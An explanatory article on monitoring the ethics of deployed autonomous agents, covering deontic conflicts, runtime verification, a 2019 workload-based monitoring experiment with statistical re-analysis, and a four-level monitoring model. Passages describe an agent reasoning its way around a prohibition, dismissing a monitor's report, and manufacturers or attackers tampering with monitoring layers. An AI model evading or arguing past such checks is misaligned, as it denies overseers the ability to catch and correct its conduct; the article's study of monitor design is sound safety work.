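# Monitoring the ethical behaviour of deployed autonomous agents

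## What it means to monitor a machine's ethics

Monitoring the ethical behaviour of an autonomous agent means observing the agent while it works and judging whether it faces an ethical conflict or is acting wrongly. The agent may be a care robot, a driverless car, a drone or a program that converses with people. Engineers have long monitored machines for ordinary faults, using sensors that detect low oil pressure, for example, or watchdog programs that restart a server when it stops responding. No standard sensor detects moral failure, so someone first has to say which moral requirements apply to the machine, and then find something measurable that changes when those requirements conflict or when the machine breaks one.

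### Which machines have ethics to monitor

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 article by the philosopher James Moor, sorts agents by how far morality enters into the way they work. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's simplest example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right amount and checks the account for funds, though nothing in it represents honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation, process it, and reach a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to turn to fiction for examples of this kind, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three ranked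 laws before they act, though he could imagine a relief robot deciding whom to help first after a hurricane. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

An artificial moral agent is a machine whose built-in or learned norms or values partly guide its choices. Moor's explicit agents clearly qualify, his implicit agents qualify in a weak sense, and the watch does not. This difference affects what an observer can examine. An observer can only look at what happens to the watch's owner, but can also check whether the cash machine's built-in safeguard worked. An explicit agent also has an internal process that handles moral information, where a conflict may leave traces.

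Monitoring a machine's ethics does not require the machine to be a full ethical agent. Moor compared ethics with chess. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. He proposed judging robots as we judge human decision-makers, area by area, by comparing their decisions with people's or by asking them to justify their decisions. He preferred justifications because people often disagree about the right decision.

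That preference looks less safe now that language models produce fluent moral justifications on request. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "facsimile problem", the difficulty of telling whether such a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The overview also recommends separating the question of moral competence from the empirical study of what models produce in morally charged situations. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) goes further and denies that language models are moral agents at all. He argues that their outputs come from learned probabilities and that nothing in the model is committed to them. Yet he accepts that people can evaluate those outputs by norms, which is all that monitoring requires. When a monitor flags an action as wrong, that judgment applies to the action and doesn't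 blame the machine, which its makers can repair or reprogram.

### When an agent cannot meet all its obligations

An ethical conflict is a situation in which two or more moral requirements bind an agent and the agent cannot meet them all. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, a 2014 paper by a computer scientist and a psychologist, wrote the two-requirement case as three formulas of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission:

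OA

OB

¬◇(A ∧ B)

The letter O stands for "it is obligatory that", and ◇ for "it is physically possible that". The agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both.

Scheutz and Malle give the example of Rob, a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. Rob is obliged to keep the patient's pain low and to get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller, which would be harmless in this case. The wireless connection is down, so Rob cannot reach the supervisor. Scheutz and Malle write the two rules as conditionals, so that Rob ought not to give the drug if it lacks permission and ought to give it if the patient is in pain. Both conditions hold, so Rob ought to give the drug and ought not to give it.

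The two rules do not contradict each other as written, and they conflict only when a bad night coincides with a broken connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses the philosopher Ruth Marcus, who called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which agents can obey all of them in all circumstances. Rob's rules are consistent by that standard, because they never conflict in a world with reliable wireless. A designer can therefore find the rules consistent and still release a robot that faces a conflict in its first week.

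The three formulas are also consistent by themselves, but adding two principles that many philosophers accept produces a contradiction. The first is that an agent who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. The second, "ought implies can", is that an agent can do whatever it ought to do. OA and OB imply O(A ∧ B) by the first principle, and this implies ◇(A ∧ B) by the second, which contradicts the third formula. Some philosophers conclude that real dilemmas cannot exist, while others accept dilemmas and give up one of the principles. The dispute matters for building a monitor because a program that applies both principles will derive a contradiction from every conflict it represents. Its designer must either treat the contradiction as the alarm or choose a weaker logic.

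Scheutz and Malle also suggest that "ought implies can" might let Rob reason its way out of its dilemma. Rob cannot obtain permission, so the obligation to obtain it lapses, and Rob may then drop the ban on giving the drug without permission. The second step is doubtful because Rob can refrain from giving the drug, so the principle leaves the ban standing. If an agent can argue itself out of a constraint this way, that is a good reason to want an observer who does not accept the same argument.

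Another choice is how strictly to read "ought". In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The duty to return it conflicts with the duty to protect people from harm, which clearly takes priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for cases in which neither requirement overrides the other, so Plato's case is an ethical conflict but not a genuine dilemma. The broader concept of ethical conflict is more useful for monitoring because the monitor does not have to determine which duty prevails, a question that often can't be settled in time and may sometimes have no answer.

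A conflict can also arise from a single rule. If two people are drowning and a rescue robot can reach only one, the duty to rescue applies to both. Software that looks only for pairs of clashing rules would miss this conflict, so it has to check what each rule requires in the situation at hand.

### Where the conflict lies

Rob's conflict lies inside one agent. ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents, set out to cover other kinds of conflict too. In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015) distinguish conflicts inside one agent, between an agent and a human operator or user, and between several agents, some of whom may be human. Their fuller list adds conflicts between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to.

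The project worked from imagined cases. In one, a car charges at a driverless vehicle on a two-lane road. If the vehicle stays in its lane, the other driver causes the crash, but if it swerves into oncoming traffic, its own program may be responsible for one. A single agent has to weigh both considerations. In another case, a failing drone can come down only on an outpost where its operator's relatives are or on a small village. The operator may choose the site for personal reasons that the drone's program has no information about. In a third, software assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. One user wants to keep the reason for an absence from another participant, while the group needs a time that suits everybody.

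Where a conflict occurs matters because a monitor may not have access to all the evidence of it. Suppose two care robots each have a duty to bring a patient out through the same narrow door at the same time. Either robot could fulfil its duty alone, but they cannot both do so. Each robot's log records one duty and a clear way to fulfil it, so only an observer with both logs can detect the conflict. Similarly, when an agent conflicts with a person, half of the evidence, the person's wishes or reasons, lies outside the machine.

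### Conflict, wrongdoing and difficulty

Being in conflict, acting wrongly and finding a decision hard are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can occur alone.

Wrongdoing, difficulty and conflict between duties can each occur alone. In Plato's example of the borrowed weapon, two duties conflict, but the answer is obvious and the person who withholds the weapon does nothing wrong. Moor's "spam zombie", a computer that a virus has configured to send junk mail to large numbers of people, is a case of wrongdoing in which no duties conflict and the computation is trivial. Choosing a move in a complicated chess position is ordinarily just difficult. A chess program may search for minutes, but no moral requirement is at stake.

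Feelings of regret or guilt are poor evidence of wrongdoing, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an army medic who must amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic and feels intense regret, although she has done no wrong. It also describes a careful driver who feels something like guilt after killing a boy whose sled slid under his car, although the driver was not at fault. Such distress shows that something bad has happened, but not whether anyone acted badly. A machine does not provide even this evidence unless somebody builds a signal into it.

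Researchers also switch between the notions of conflict and difficulty. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, a later ETHICAA report, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) first define a dilemma as a choice between two options, each supported by ethical reasons, when the agent cannot carry out both, which is conflict. A few lines later they treat a dilemma as a choice for which an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option, which is closer to difficulty. An agent with a strict ranking of its rules could often face dilemmas of the first kind but almost never the second. A monitor that watches for indecision would then report almost no dilemmas, while one that compares active obligations would report many. Testing a monitor therefore requires cases that separate conflict from difficulty.

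### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Computer scientists have a precise definition of a monitor that ethics can borrow. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A trace is a record of the system's states or actions so far, in order. The monitor may read the trace while the system runs or from a recording afterwards.

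Verification before release covers more possible behaviour than monitoring does. In model checking, one common method, a program examines every possible run of a model of the system to see whether any breaks a stated rule. A monitor examines only the run that is happening, so it cannot show whether other runs would break the rule. But it checks the real machine in its real surroundings, and it can work on a system whose inner design nobody outside the manufacturer has seen.

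Dennis and colleagues formalised and verified a robot's procedure for choosing the action that is safest for humans. Boissier and colleagues object that the proof covers one ethical rule, which all the agents and the observer must share, and that ethics enters only when the robot chooses between actions. A proof of this sort can show that the robot follows its procedure, but finding out whether the procedure suits a situation its designers never imagined requires observing the robot in use.

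Enforcement begins when someone or something changes the agent's action. Scheutz and Malle added a simple form of it to DIARC, their control architecture for robots. Before the robot acts, a component checks whether the action is on a list of impermissible ones. If it is, the component searches for a permissible alternative. If there is none, the component can consult a moral reasoning module, which may recommend overriding the prohibition because holding back would be worse. Without an override, the robot's script fails. The first check is monitoring and the rest is enforcement, because a monitor alone would record the forbidden action and let the robot perform it.

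The distinction between monitoring and enforcement matters for safety as well as terminology. A false alarm from a system that only monitors wastes somebody's time, but if the system can also intervene, a false alarm can stop a robot halfway through lifting a patient.

### Sign, verdict and response

Any monitor of this kind has a sign, which is something measurable in or about the agent; a verdict, which is the conclusion drawn from the sign; and a response, which is what happens next. Leucker and Schallhart describe similar layers for reliable software, which are, from bottom to top, logging, monitoring, diagnosis of the cause, and mitigation.

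Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicine that the company has promised a customer by noon. At ten to twelve, a pedestrian falls on the pavement in front of the robot and does not get up. The robot could call for help and stay until somebody arrives, but then the medicine would be late. It ought to deliver on time and it ought to help, but it cannot do both. Most people would say that helping comes first, so this conflict is fairly easy to resolve.

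Several signs may indicate that a robot faces a moral conflict. Its software may list two active obligations with incompatible plans, or its planner may switch back and forth between routes. Its processor may be working harder than usual, which is the kind of sign that Davison, Sharna and Davison proposed in 2019. A camera across the street may show the robot standing beside a person on the ground. These signs can disagree, and roadworks could keep the planner just as busy when there is no moral conflict. Internal signs can at best reveal the conflicts that the robot's own software represents in some form. If its vision system classifies a fallen pedestrian as an obstacle, the robot will steer around them and record no conflict, even though the person still needs help.

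The verdict might be "conflict" or "no conflict", or it might describe conduct, such as "the robot failed to help". Leucker and Schallhart require a third value, "inconclusive", for cases that the trace so far does not decide. They also show that the verdict on some sensible rules is always inconclusive. If the rule is that the robot must eventually call for help when a person falls, no finite record can prove a breach, because the robot might still call in the next second. Nor can it prove lasting compliance, because another person might fall later. If the robot must call within thirty seconds, a monitor can detect a breach at second thirty-one. Writing a moral requirement so that a monitor can check it often means adding a deadline that the original duty did not contain, and someone has to justify the deadline chosen.

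The monitor can respond by simply logging the case. It can also escalate the case, which means passing it to a person or outside body for a decision. Here, the monitor alerts a human dispatcher, who sees the camera image, calls an ambulance and tells the customer that the medicine will be late. If the monitor itself cancels the delivery and holds the robot in place, that is enforcement. Belloni and colleagues list delay and delegation among the ways of managing a conflict, along with giving up a goal and looking for new information. Delay is the risky option here because the pedestrian may need help immediately.

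## Reading ethical conflict from a computer's workload

*Challenges in Monitoring Machine Ethics* (Davison, Sharna and Davison, 2019) proposes looking for signs of ethical conflict in a machine's workload. It starts from the observation that a machine may not show such a conflict the way people show moral distress. But a machine has to compute to make a decision, and operating systems already record how much processor time, memory, disk access and network traffic that takes. If an ethical conflict changed those figures, a monitor could detect it without access to the machine's reasoning, even in a product whose maker keeps the software secret.

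### The experiment

The three researchers took 150 samples of processor, memory, disk and network use from a single Windows 7 computer during office work. The computer faced no ethical conflict, so the samples could only show ordinary load. They hypothesised that the four measures correlate and examined this with a principal component analysis in the statistics program SPSS.

A correlation between processor and disk use would have helped a monitor. If the two normally rose and fell together, heavy processor use with an idle disk would stand out, even if neither figure was unusual on its own. Without such a pattern, the monitor has to assess each measure separately.

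Principal component analysis looks for a few combined measures that could replace a larger number of original ones. The usual version first rescales each measure so that its average is 0 and its variance, which describes how widely it spreads, is 1. Four measures then have a total variance of 4. Next, the program forms a weighted sum:

z = a₁ × processor + a₂ × memory + a₃ × disk + a₄ × network

Principal component analysis combines the measures into a weighted sum, z. It chooses the weights, whose squares must add up to 1, so that z varies as much as possible from sample to sample. The resulting z is the first principal component. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones (Cangelosi and Goriely, 2007, *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*). There are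 as many components as measures, and the variance of each component is its eigenvalue.

For example, if two measures have a positive correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. With a correlation of 0.9 they are 1.9 and 0.1, so a single combined "activity" figure would hold 95% of the variance, and the analyst could drop the other component without losing much information. With a correlation of zero both eigenvalues are 1, and dropping either component would lose half the variance.

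Davison and colleagues obtained these eigenvalues for their four measures:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.246 | 31% |
| 2 | 1.033 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.903 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.819 | 20% |

The first two components hold 57% of the variance. That is a poor result, because two components out of four would hold 50% even if the measures were unrelated. When the method works well, two components can hold far more, and *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* describes a share above 95% as not unusual. The correlations were also weak, ranging from −0.155 to 0.140, so one measure accounts for at most about 2% of the variance in another. The researchers rejected their hypothesis.

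### Are the four measures related at all?

The calculations in this part and the next are not in the 2019 paper, though they use only its published figures.

Bartlett's test of sphericity checks whether a set of correlations differs from what unrelated measures would produce by chance. It uses the determinant of the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of measures. The determinant is 1 if every correlation is zero, and 0 if one measure can be calculated exactly from the others. Davison and colleagues published a determinant of 0.951. The determinant also equals the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the published eigenvalues multiply to 0.952 (1.246 × 1.033 × 0.903 × 0.819), so the figures agree apart from rounding.

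SAS's *Bartlett's sphericity test* (2022) gives the formula for the test statistic, where N is the number of samples, p the number of measures and R the correlation matrix:

χ² = −ln(det R) × (N − 1 − (2p + 5)/6)

With the published figures:

χ² = 0.0502 × (150 − 1 − 13/6) = 0.0502 × 146.8 ≈ 7.4

The test has p(p − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 6 here, one for each pair of measures. If the four measures were unrelated, a value of 7.4 or more would occur in about 29% of samples. The usual threshold for claiming a relation is 5%, which requires a value of about 12.6. The data therefore do not show that any of the measures are related. IBM's SPSS help page *KMO and Bartlett's Test* describes unrelated variables as unsuitable for this kind of structure detection. The test was also easy to run, since IBM's *Factor Analysis Descriptives* lists it among the same options as the determinant.

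For comparison, SAS ran the test on a well-known set of iris flower measurements, which also has four variables and 150 observations. Three of its correlations exceed 0.8, and the test statistic is 706.96.

A result of 7.4 makes a strong relation between the measures unlikely. A single correlation of 0.3 in the sample, with the other five at zero, would have given a statistic of about 13.8 and passed the usual standard for statistical significance. The test could have missed a much weaker relation, so the result does not prove that the measures are independent.

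The probability of 29% is also approximate. EFAtools' *Bartlett's test of sphericity*, the manual page for a statistics package, warns that the test requires multivariate normality, roughly a bell-shaped distribution for all the measures jointly. Computer load often doesn't fit this shape, because it stays near zero and then jumps. The test also treats the 150 samples as independent, but readings taken close together on one machine tend to be similar. This usually makes chance correlations larger, so correcting for it would probably weaken the case for a relation further.

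### Why two components seemed to matter

Two of the four eigenvalues are above 1, and a common rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps only the components with those eigenvalues. The reasoning is that a component with an eigenvalue above 1 holds more variance than one original measure does. But the average eigenvalue is always 1, so at least one must be above 1 unless they are all equal. Two measures with a correlation of 0.01 have eigenvalues of 1.01 and 0.99, so the rule would keep the first component even though the measures are almost uncorrelated.

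Cangelosi and Goriely show this with a table of random numbers, 300 rows by 9 columns. Four of its eigenvalues exceeded 1, and the largest was 1.21. In Davison and colleagues' data, the rule keeps a component at 1.033 as meaningful and drops one at 0.903 as noise, though the difference between them is small. *Risky Business*, an article about factor analysis of survey data, criticises this all-or-nothing treatment. It also mentions Raîche's observation that 1.40 looks like a threshold for randomness, though Raîche did not propose it as a rule. Both components retained in Davison and colleagues' data fall below 1.40.

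Parallel analysis is a better check. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes it, the analyst generates many random datasets (100 in that study) with the same number of variables and observations as the real data, then calculates their eigenvalues. A component counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the chosen threshold, either the average or the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues.

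A rough version of this check can be done without simulation. For four measures, the squared distances of the eigenvalues from 1 add up to twice the sum of the six squared correlations. If the measures are unrelated, each squared correlation averages 1/149 with 150 samples, so the total should average about 0.081. In the published results the total is 0.104, which is somewhat above average but well within what chance produces, as Bartlett's test also indicates.

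Even a component that passed such a check would be a weighted sum of all four measures, not a single variable such as "CPU". SPSS lists components by size, so the first row of the table has no special connection with the measure the analyst entered first. The analyst has to look at the weights to learn how processor use contributes to each component.

The weights themselves are unreliable here. Cangelosi and Goriely use a rule of thumb that an eigenvalue λ has a sampling error of about λ√(2/N), and they treat neighbouring eigenvalues as inseparable if the gap between them is less than 1.5 times this error. With 150 samples, the error for 1.246 is about 0.144, so the gap must be at least 0.216 for the eigenvalues to count as separate. The gap to the next eigenvalue is 0.213, just under this threshold, and the remaining gaps are smaller relative to their errors. With another 150 samples from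 the same computer, the components could well combine the four measures in different proportions. A monitor that used "component 1" as its sign would then track something different after each recalibration.

### From conflict to workload

None of this counts against the idea that conflict leaves a trace in a computer's load, because the computer was never in conflict. The case for the idea rests on an argument, which needs five premises when written out in full:

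1. A person in moral conflict shows signs of distress that others can notice.
2. A machine in conflict may show no such outward signs.
3. The machine deals with the conflict by computing, so the conflict changes its computation.
4. The change is large enough to show up in processor, memory, disk or network use against the ordinary ups and downs.
5. Few other events cause a similar change.

If all five hold, a monitor can infer conflict from workload.

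The comparison with people gives a reason to look for some sign of ethical conflict, but little reason to expect it in the processor's workload, because distress is different from mental effort. The army medic who has to amputate a leg may know at once what she must do and still be visibly distressed. Workload could at best reveal something like effort, so it would not reveal a terrible conflict that an agent settled instantly.

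An ethical conflict can change what an agent computes by sending its program down a different branch, but the agent need not compute more. Small differences can still be informative. Security researchers have recovered secret encryption keys just by timing a computer's calculations. However, they knew the algorithm and could repeat the measurement many times, while a care robot may meet a given conflict only once.

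The small size of the signal is a more practical problem. Comparing a few rules may take a millisecond. If the monitor averages processor use over one second, that millisecond is 0.1% of one processor core's time, far less than the load from a web page opening in the background. The office recordings could help, since they show how much the load varies when no ethical conflict is involved. Measuring only the agent's process instead of the whole computer would remove much of the background load.

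Other causes of load inside the agent would remain. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) discusses a system that monitors the environment. More frequent readings improve its data but may intrude on people's privacy or disturb wildlife. They also use more processor time, disk space and network capacity, even in an empty desert where no one's privacy is at stake. A workload monitor would detect the effect of the chosen action and could easily misclassify it as the effect of the conflict.

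### When conflict would cost computation

Whether an ethical conflict shows up in the computer's workload depends mostly on the agent's design. The agent has to represent both of the conflicting requirements, and detecting the conflict has to trigger work that the agent would otherwise skip. That work also has to run on the monitored computer and last long enough for the monitor to register it.

An agent with a separate procedure for conflicts could meet these conditions. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019) proposes a reasoning loop in which an agent considers the preferences of the agents around it and combines rules with calculations of benefit to identify and resolve conflicts of interest. One of its cases is two agents that cannot pass through a bottleneck at the same time. If the agent starts the more demanding calculation only after it has found a conflict, its processor use should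 rise then. If it models every agent's preferences all the time, most of the processing happens even when there is no conflict.

Scheutz and Malle's DIARC might also show a rise in workload, since it searches for an alternative only when the planned action is forbidden. But that search would run even if a harmless alternative were available and no duties conflicted, so the extra load would not be specific to ethical conflict.

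*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) uses Damm and colleagues' definition of conflict, in which an agent has difficulty deciding because, given its beliefs, no available strategy clearly outperforms the others. An agent that keeps searching until one option is clearly ahead would work longer in such a case. The extra work would reflect the difficulty of the decision, which need not be an ethical one. Choosing between two equally good parking spaces could keep the agent busy for just as long. An agent that picks at random when options are nearly level would not slow down at all.

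The same paper distinguishes between resolving a conflict, delegating it to an outside authority, and handing over control. Each could leave a different trace. An agent that works out its own solution uses the processor, while one that asks a person for a decision sends a message and then waits. One that hands over control may become less busy. A monitor that looked only for a rise in processor use could miss the last two agents, even though they had recognised the conflict and acted on it.

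Resolving an ethical conflict can take less computation than making an ordinary choice if the rules are strictly ranked. Slides from the FEAR workshop present an agent program that chooses between tasks by Asimov's three laws: prevent harm to humans, then obey orders, then protect itself. A proof shows that if the program picks a task that is worse for its own safety than an alternative, the chosen task must be better than that alternative for human safety or for obeying orders.

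A program might compare options law by law and stop at the first difference. If someone orders it to keep delivering parcels while an injured person needs help, it needs only one comparison, on human safety. If it has to choose between two corridors that are equally safe for people and equally compatible with its orders, it needs three comparisons, one for each law, even though there is no conflict.

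Another property in the slides is that the agent eventually settles on one of three tasks. This holds only if the orderings are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without transitivity, an agent might cycle between the options and use a lot of processor time. The monitor would then be detecting a flaw in the rankings, whether or not the options involved a moral conflict.

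In other designs, the workload hardly changes. A controller that looks up its action in a precomputed table does the same work for every entry. A typical language model performs nearly the same amount of arithmetic for each word fragment it produces, whatever the subject. It may write more when a request raises a moral problem, but it also writes more when someone asks for a long recipe. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for conflict in the model's internal representations instead of its workload. If the model runs in a distant data centre, the user's computer records little more than network traffic.

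An engineer who knows that the agent has a special procedure for conflicts can have the program record each time the procedure runs, which is easier and more specific than inferring conflict from processor use. Workload monitoring is most useful to outsiders who cannot see the program, but they don't know whether its design makes conflicts take more processing. To find out, they would have to put the agent into known conflicts and measure its processor use.

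### The experiment that was to follow

Davison and colleagues planned, as their next step, to inject ethical conflicts based on Asimov's laws and see whether the workload changed. But office software does not contain these laws, so the experimenters would have to add a program that does, and the load would then depend on how they wrote it. A rise in processor use would show that their own conflict procedure took a lot of computation, but it would be little evidence about a care robot from another manufacturer.

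The choice of conflict also matters. An order to hurt someone sets the second law against the first, and the ranking of the laws resolves it immediately. Contradictory orders from two people and the case of the two drowning people each create a conflict within a single law. The ranking cannot settle these conflicts, so they are more likely to make an agent search, if its design includes a search. It would be useful to compare them with equally complicated tasks that involve no moral conflict.

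The planned experiment appears to have no published results as of October 2026. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (February 2026) still lists detecting emerging ethical conflicts in running systems as an open research question.

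## A four-level monitoring model, from firmware to outside help

The workload data came only from a computer's operating system. In the same 2019 paper, Davison, Sharna and Davison propose monitoring an agent at four levels, from the machine's chips up to the people around it. They call the levels Intuition, Commandment, Conscious and Spiritual.

At the Intuition level, the firmware, which is software the manufacturer stores in a device's chips, checks for absolutes such as injury to a person. At the Commandment level, the agent is hosted by a hypervisor, a program that runs other software inside a simulated computer. The hypervisor reports transgressions to the agent. The Conscious level is ethical reasoning inside the agent's own program. At the Spiritual level, the machine shows signs of distress and asks people for guidance.

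| Level | What it can observe | What it can do | Typical speed | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition (firmware) | Sensor readings and commands to motors or brakes | Raise an alarm, or block a command if it controls the device | Microseconds to milliseconds | The manufacturer, a chip supplier, or an attacker with the signing key |
| Commandment (hypervisor) | The agent's memory, files, network traffic and requests to devices | Report to the agent, or pause it | Milliseconds for a simple rule, longer for reading memory | The manufacturer, the fleet operator, or an attacker who breaks out of the simulated computer |
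| Conscious (the agent) | Its own goals, rules and beliefs about the situation | Weigh duties and change the plan | Milliseconds to seconds | Anyone who can update the program or feed it false information |
| Spiritual (outside help) | Whatever the machine displays or sends, and whatever people notice for themselves | Advise, send help or take over | Seconds to hours | Anyone who can fake or block a signal, or mislead the person who answers |

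The model is a proposal, so the speeds are estimates for present-day equipment.

### A passenger who needs the car to speed

Davison and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose passenger has a medical emergency and needs it to speed. The car ought to keep to the limit, which protects everyone else on the road, but it also ought to get the passenger to hospital quickly. If the limit is 100 km/h and the hospital is 20 km away, the drive takes 12 minutes at the limit and a little over 9 minutes at 130 km/h. Saving nearly three minutes could matter a great deal for a severe allergic reaction but hardly at all for a broken wrist.

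Firmware can receive the car's speed from a wheel sensor within milliseconds and detect an impact through a crash sensor, but neither sensor measures the passenger's condition. A firmware check for injury by collision does not trigger here, because there has been no collision. If the firmware also enforces a top speed, it holds the car to that speed however ill the passenger is. The goal of preventing injury does not settle whether the car should speed, because speeding could injure people outside the car and keeping to the limit could leave the passenger without treatment. The firmware cannot weigh these two risks, because it can only compare a reading, such as the force of an impact, with a fixed number.

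The hypervisor can compare the agent's speed commands with a map of speed limits. At 130 km/h it reports a transgression, which is correct under traffic law, but it would send the same report if a software fault had caused the speeding. An engineer could write an exception for life-threatening emergencies in the "unless" part of a SLEEC rule, but then the hypervisor has to determine whether there is an emergency. That information may be in the agent's memory, which the hypervisor receives as raw bytes. To interpret them, it needs a description of how the agent's program arranges its data, and an update to the agent can make that description wrong. The hypervisor could query the agent instead, but then its check would no longer be independent.

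Another weakness is that the hypervisor reports a violation to the agent that committed it. Rob, the care robot in Scheutz and Malle's example, might reason its way around the ban on giving drugs without permission, and an agent like that could dismiss the hypervisor's report in the same way. Copying the report to a log that the agent cannot alter would at least let someone else notice the violation.

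Of the three levels inside the car, only the agent's own program can represent the situation as a conflict. It can combine the cabin camera footage, the passenger's words and the distance to the hospital, then decide whether to speed, keep to the limit or head for an ambulance coming the other way. It is also the easiest level to mislead, because a passenger who is late for a flight can fake chest pain without hacking anything.

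At the outermost level, the car could flash its lights and call an emergency dispatcher, who can question the passenger, send an ambulance to meet the car or advise the car on how to proceed. A car at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a dispatcher can help decide how to drive the next 20 km but not whether to brake for a child. The call also depends on the agent recognising the emergency, unless the passenger can press a button to make it. Researchers have also used robots to study how people respond to a machine's displays of distress.

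On this trip, the firmware reports nothing, the hypervisor reports an offence, the agent records a conflict and the dispatcher receives a request for help. If the car speeds and the agent has recorded an emergency and called for help, the speeding is probably a deliberate exception. Without such a record, a fault is more likely. Someone has to collect the records from every level to compare them this way.

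Lower levels are harder to tamper with mainly because fewer people can change them. Many chips run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, and a small program usually has fewer flaws to exploit than a large one. These measures protect the check but not its input. If the agent's vision software wrongly reports "no person ahead", even perfectly secure firmware will approve the command to accelerate. The firmware needs its own sensor to be independent of the agent.

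A signature also does not protect against the company that holds the key. The roboticist Alan Winfield warns that an unscrupulous manufacturer might build unethical behaviour into its robots to exploit vulnerable users, and he compares this with the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engine-control software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. Such software is close to the most trusted level of the four-level model. Winfield thinks no technical measure would remove the risk, though he considers damage to a company's reputation a significant deterrent.

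### What passes through the BIOS

Davison and colleagues justify the firmware level by claiming that every software action passes through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a personal computer. If that were true, a monitor in the BIOS could observe everything the agent did. The claim roughly fits the computers of the early 1980s, when programs often used the BIOS to read disks. Even then, many programs wrote directly to the screen's memory because it was faster.

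Modern firmware, which usually follows a standard called UEFI, tests the hardware, loads the operating system and does little after that. Windows and Linux use their own drivers to control disks, network cards and graphics processors. Many of these devices copy data directly into memory, so neither the processor nor the firmware handles each transfer. The operating system still calls the firmware for a few services, such as storing start-up settings or restarting the machine.

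Some firmware can still interrupt a running system. Intel and AMD processors have a "system management mode", which suspends the operating system while firmware handles an event such as overheating. An engineer could put a monitor there, but it would have to search memory for signs of trouble, and each search would stall the whole computer. Frequent stalls would be dangerous in a computer that steers a car.

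A more basic problem is that most of what a program does is computation, which involves no request to any device. When an agent compares two duties, the processor carries out the instructions directly, without involving the BIOS or, normally, the hypervisor. The hypervisor takes over only when the hosted software does something the processor treats as privileged, or when a timer or device interrupts. Some hypervisors also give the hosted software direct control of a graphics card for speed, so they don't receive each command sent to the card.

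The claim works much better for the parts that move a robot or a car. In a typical car, the driving computer sends messages to separate controllers for the motor, brakes and steering, each with its own firmware rather than a single shared BIOS. Every command to accelerate has to go through the motor controller, so a check there would cover them all, though it would not detect the agent's reasoning or any harm the agent does by talking. A designer who wants the Intuition level to be hard to bypass should therefore put it in these controllers.

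### How much several levels add

The main argument for having several levels is that one may catch what another misses. Suppose that three monitors each miss 20% of ethical conflicts, and that their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The chance that all three miss the same conflict is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Out of 1,000 conflicts, a single monitor would miss 200 and the three together would miss 8.

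Suppose all three monitors rely on the same cabin camera, and every miss happens because the camera failed to show the passenger collapsing. They then miss the same 200 conflicts, so the second and third add nothing. A shared rule set has the same effect. If it has no rule about medical emergencies, all three monitors will overlook the duty to the passenger, even if they apply the rules perfectly.

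Real monitors are likely to fall between these extremes, but a small shared weakness goes a long way. Suppose a shared fault makes all three miss 2% of conflicts, a tenth of each monitor's total. To bring each monitor's overall rate to 20%, it must miss about 18.4% of the remaining conflicts independently. The joint rate is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184³ ≈ 0.026

or 2.6%, more than three times the figure for full independence. If the shared fault accounts for half of each monitor's misses, the joint rate is about 10%.

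Monitors can also miss the same conflicts without sharing any parts, because some conflicts are hard for everyone. Suppose 80% of conflicts are easy, and each monitor misses 5% of those. The other 20% are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of them. The average is still 20%. Even if the monitors fail independently within each group, the joint rate is

0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.1025

which is again about 10%, and almost all of the missed conflicts are hard ones. A test that included only easy conflicts would give a joint miss rate of about 0.01% and make the combination look almost perfect.

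Adding levels also increases false alarms if any one level can raise the alarm. Suppose three independent monitors each wrongly flag 5% of conflict-free cases and miss 20% of real conflicts. If one flag is enough, together they wrongly flag 14.3% of conflict-free cases and miss 0.8% of conflicts. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts false alarms to 0.7% but raises missed conflicts to 10.4%. The one-flag rule is acceptable for a log that someone reads at the end of the day, but a monitor that can stop the car probably needs something closer to the two-of-three rule.

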